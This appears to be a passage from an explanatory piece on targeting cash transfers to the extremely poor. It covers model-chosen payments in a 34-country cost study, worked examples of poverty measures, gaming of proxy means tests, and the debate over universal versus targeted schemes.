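Most of the models described so far predict what a household consumes, and a separate rule turns the prediction into a payment. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and two colleagues instead trained models to choose the payments that would leave as little poverty as possible. They estimated in September 2026 that reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each of 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year, about four times the cost if governments knew exactly who was poor and about a fifth of the cost of a universal basic income.

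### The surveys and the traits

The 34 countries have 76% of the world's extremely poor people, those who consume less than $2.15 a day in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices. In the surveys, the share of people below that line ranges from 1% in Mexico to 84% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The researchers trained their models on 60% of the households in each survey and tested them on the other 40%, following a plan they wrote in advance.

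To decide which traits the models could use, the study collected the questions from proxy means tests (PMTs) in six countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Peru. It then dropped the ones an official would struggle to check, such as the age of the house or whether the family uses fertiliser. This left between 40 and 420 traits, depending on the survey.

### Four households with known incomes

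A model that minimises poverty needs a measure of it, such as the poverty rate (the share of people below the poverty line) or the poverty gap (the total amount by which they fall short of that line).

Suppose four households have incomes of 95, 90, 60 and 40, the poverty line is 100, and the programme has 15 to spend. To minimise the poverty rate, it should pay 5 to the first household and 10 to the second, which brings both up to the line. It could instead pay all 15 to the poorest household.

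| | Before | Pay the two nearest the line | Pay the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households below the line | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total gap | 115 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 5,325 | 5,200 | 3,750 |

Minimising the poverty rate halves the number of poor households but gives nothing to the two poorest. The poverty gap falls by 15 whichever poor household gets the money, as long as no payment takes a household above the line. Squaring the shortfalls gives more weight to large ones, so the sum of squares falls by 125 if the programme pays the two households nearest the line and by 1,575 if it pays the poorest.

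### When incomes are uncertain

If a programme knows every household's income, minimising the poverty gap gives it no reason to prefer the household on 40 to the one on 90. Real programmes have only predictions, and this uncertainty gives them a reason to favour households that are probably poorer. A dollar reduces the gap by a dollar only if the household receiving it is still below the poverty line, so the expected reduction from the next dollar, in dollars, equals the chance that the household is still poor.

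Suppose, with invented numbers, that households of type A consume from 40 to 120, with every amount equally likely, and households of type B consume from 80 to 160, also with every amount equally likely. The line is again 100, so 75% of type A and 25% of type B are poor. The next dollar reduces the gap by 75 cents on average if it goes to type A and by 25 cents if it goes to type B, so the model pays type A first. Once every type A household has received 40, only 25% of them are still below the line, and further money goes equally to both types.

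In general, the payment that minimises the gap is

poverty line − q,

where q is the amount that a given share of similar households consume less than. If q is above the line, the household gets nothing. The share is the same for everybody, and it gets smaller as the budget grows. In the example it is 25%, so q is 60 for type A and 100 for type B, and the payments are 40 and zero. The researchers estimated q by quantile regression, the method that would have missed fewer poor households in Kenya, using neural networks.

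A model that minimises the rate gives money first to the households that the next dollar is most likely to lift over the line. In the example the two types tie, because a dollar lifts 1 in 80 households of either type. If type A's consumption ranged from 20 to 120 instead, it would be poorer, but a dollar would lift only 1 in 100 of its households, so the model would pay type B first. The researchers proved that when a model minimises the gap, a type of household that is likely to be poorer than another across the board never gets the smaller payment.

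### What it would cost

The table shows the yearly cost of getting the poverty rate down to 1% in every one of the 34 countries.

| Method | Cost per year | Relative to the model's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information about consumption | $52 billion | 25% |
| Payments chosen by the model | $211 billion | 100% |
| One fixed payment in each country, for selected households | $293 billion | 139% |
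| Payments based only on location | $306 billion | 145% |
| The same payment for everyone in a country, as small as possible | $370 billion | 175% |
| $2.15 a day for everyone | $1,110 billion | 526% |

*In 2023 dollars. The last four amounts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.*

The comparison with a universal basic income overstates the savings from targeting. Almost nobody needs the full $2.15 a day to reach the poverty line, because even very poor people consume something. A smaller universal payment would reach the same goal for $370 billion, and by this fairer comparison targeting saves 43% rather than 81%. In some of the poorest countries it saves very little, because most people there need the money.

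Not knowing who is poor adds more to the cost in some countries than in others. Reducing the poverty rate to 1% costs between 1.3 and 14.7 times a country's poverty gap, and the multiple tends to be highest where poverty is rare and the poor are hard to find. The 2025 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* covered 23 countries and put the overall multiple at 5.5 rather than 4.0, so the figure depends a good deal on the choice of countries and the analysis.

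Training the model on poverty itself mattered less than one might expect. If every recipient in a country gets the same amount, an ordinary PMT does about as well as a model trained to minimise the poverty gap, provided the amount is right. Most of the improvement comes from varying the payments and making them large enough. In Togo, the best fixed payment was $1.59 per person a day, about three-quarters of the poverty line. Programmes that use PMTs typically pay about 20% of what poor people already consume. With payments that small, no budget in the simulations could reduce poverty much, because most recipients would still be below the line.

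The choice between minimising the rate and minimising the gap also made little difference. Models trained to minimise the rate were no cheaper, even for reducing the rate, because they have to estimate how many households sit at each point just below the line, which takes more data. The researchers also trained models to maximise average log consumption, which gives some value to gains above the line. With the same budgets, the gap-minimising payments came within 1% of those models' result. Real predictions are too imprecise to pick out the families just below the line, so models with different objectives pay many of the same people. The objectives look very different in the example of the four households because their incomes are known.

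Few of these governments could fund this alone, since the average cost is 16% of a country's GDP. Extending the estimate to the whole world, the researchers calculate that lowering the global poverty rate to 1% would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of global GDP. Rich countries in the OECD gave $223 billion in aid for all purposes in 2023 and have since cut it sharply.

### What the simulations leave out

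All these figures come from simulations on survey data. The people surveyed could not gain a payment by hiding a motorbike, no official changed their answers, and every household received exactly what the model assigned it. The models also used fresh data on everyone, which a government could get only by visiting every home again each time it recalculated the payments. The estimates are therefore closer to the best a government could do than to what it should expect.

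The researchers also left out the cost of running the programme, but this is probably a small omission. Registering a household usually costs $1 to $3, and delivering payments costs about 1% to 3% of the amount delivered.

Manipulation could be a bigger problem when payments vary with every trait, because nearly any recipient can gain money by giving a false answer, not just a family near a cutoff.

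Even when a model uses only checkable traits, people can change those traits. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) examines Indonesia's cash transfers of 2005, 2008 and 2013. The later rounds ranked households partly by employment and occupation. In the first year after them, formal employment fell by around 8%, mainly because recipients became less likely to take formal jobs, not because they left the ones they had. Pritadrajati thinks they feared that a registered job would disqualify them from future aid. The effect was short-lived, but staying out of formal work is more worrying than hiding a television. The 34-country models also take into account how a household makes its living.

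### The case for paying everyone

Some critics think governments should stop ranking poor families. In a question-and-answer document written with the research organisation Development Pathways, Human Rights Watch (2023) urged governments to build universal social security and avoid narrow means-testing. In this debate, "universal" often means everyone in a category, such as all children or all older people, rather than everyone in the country.

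The critics mainly cite how many people targeting misses. Development Pathways examined 38 programmes and registries in 23 countries and found that poverty-targeted schemes missed between 44% and 97% of their intended recipients. Bolivia's universal pension missed 8% and Mongolia's universal child benefit 2%. Stephen Kidd, a development economist who has tested PMTs in several countries and compares them to a lottery, found error rates of 82% in Indonesia and 90% in Rwanda, according to iAfrica.

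These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. Checking ages for a pension is easier than identifying the poor, and a hungry 30-year-old who gets no pension doesn't count as an error. Error rates also depend heavily on how many places a programme has. Drawing names at random for a programme that covers 10% of the population would miss 90% of the poor, so Kidd's figures are hard to judge without knowing the size of the schemes. But Development Pathways also found that universal schemes did best at reaching people in extreme poverty, the group that targeted programmes are supposed to find.

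Age has other advantages over a poverty score. A family wrongly refused a child benefit can prove the child's age with a birth certificate, whereas the families in Jordan had no document that could prove a prediction wrong. Human Rights Watch (2025) objects to the surveillance and data collection that poverty targeting requires, and Human Rights Watch (2022) argues that such programmes are prone to corruption and can stigmatise the people they help. *Exclusion by design*, a critical review of PMTs, adds that they cause conflict within communities. Colombia's altered scores are an example of corruption, and Indonesia's protests are an example of conflict. In a report published by the Church of Sweden, advocates of universal schemes also point out that the poor are not a fixed group. A family that was comfortable last year may need help now, and a benefit it already receives will reach it without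 anyone having to notice the change.

Human Rights Watch (2023) also cites research suggesting that societies with universal policies tend to have less inequality. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because countries that can collect enough tax to pay for universal benefits might well be more equal even without them.

### A fixed budget

The usual objection to sharing a fixed budget among everyone is that it leaves less for the poor. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 300 of them poor, and $30,000 to spend. A model with an exclusion error of 40% selects 300 households.

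| | Pay everyone | Pay the selected households |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | $30 | $100 |
| Poor households paid | 300 | 180 |
| Total reaching poor households | $9,000 | $18,000 |

Targeting doubles the money that reaches poor households, but 120 of them get nothing. The Church of Sweden report, which advocates universal schemes, acknowledges that poverty-targeted schemes cost less because they cover fewer people and often pay lower benefits.

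They answer that the budget isn't fixed. Development Pathways calls investment in social protection "a political choice" and expects politicians to find more money for a programme that benefits more voters. Kidd makes the same case in *The Political Economy of ‘Targeting’ of Social Security Schemes*, under the motto that "programmes for the poor tend to be poor programmes", using the history of social security in rich countries and current schemes elsewhere.

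How much more money would voters have to provide? For a universal payment to get as much to the poor as a targeted one, its budget must be larger by a factor of

(1 − inclusion error) / poverty rate.

In the district above, this is 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 84% of people are extremely poor, it is at most 1.2, even with perfect targeting. In Mexico, where 1% are, it is 50 even if only half the model's payments go to extremely poor people. The political argument is therefore convincing for very poor countries, where a little extra support would be enough, but much less so where extreme poverty is rare. Even if universal programmes have historically attracted bigger budgets, a fiftyfold increase is not plausible.

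### Better predictions, more places or larger payments

A targeted programme has to decide how much to spend on prediction. Suppose it has 50 places in an area with 330 poor households, and 40 of the 50 households it selects are poor. A perfect model would reach 10 more poor households. Adding 50 places could easily reach 35 more, even if the model is a bit less accurate further down its list.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* applies this reasoning to a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. The simulated programme starts with questionnaire data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them. Improving prediction here means surveying more households rather than using a better algorithm, because a model can't rank a household without data on it. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, paying one more household helped far more than surveying one more. But each payment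 cost $100 and each questionnaire $13, so the programme's existing balance between the two was about right.

When the researchers gave much more weight to the very poorest, using the same steep scale as in the Bangladesh comparison, the programme did better by cutting places to pay for more questionnaires. Reaching somebody below the poverty line is fairly easy in a country where a third of people are poor, but finding the worst off takes more information. Changing the objective had little effect on the results in the 34-country simulations, but here it changed how the government should spend its budget.

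A third option is to make larger payments to fewer people. With data on 20% of households, the typical programme could do more good this way, but with a much bigger budget it did better by making smaller payments to more people.

Information about who is poor is also worth more when a programme has more money to distribute. In the 34-country study's comparison for Togo, a household questionnaire cost $16 million more than free satellite data but saved $272 million in payments, because using satellite data alone raised the cost of reaching a 1% poverty rate by 18%. If the same percentage held for smaller programmes, the questionnaire would save more than it cost only on budgets above roughly $105 million a year. Similarly, in Bangladesh, asset surveys beat phone records only above a certain budget per household.

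When budgets are small, paying whole areas may be the better choice. Jacobsen and Kohli found that this is more likely when inequality between areas is high, because a family's address is then a good guide to its needs. A programme gains more from telling households apart when every area has a similar mix of rich and poor.

A programme can also improve its payments without new data by allowing for the uncertainty in each prediction. Yamin scored payment rules in nine African countries by how close they brought households to the poverty line, where a government that knew everyone's consumption would score 100%. The usual rule, which treats predictions as exact, scored 14.6% with ordinary regression and 20.7% with a more flexible machine-learning model. A rule that kept the ordinary regression but allowed for the uncertainty in each prediction scored 24.5%.
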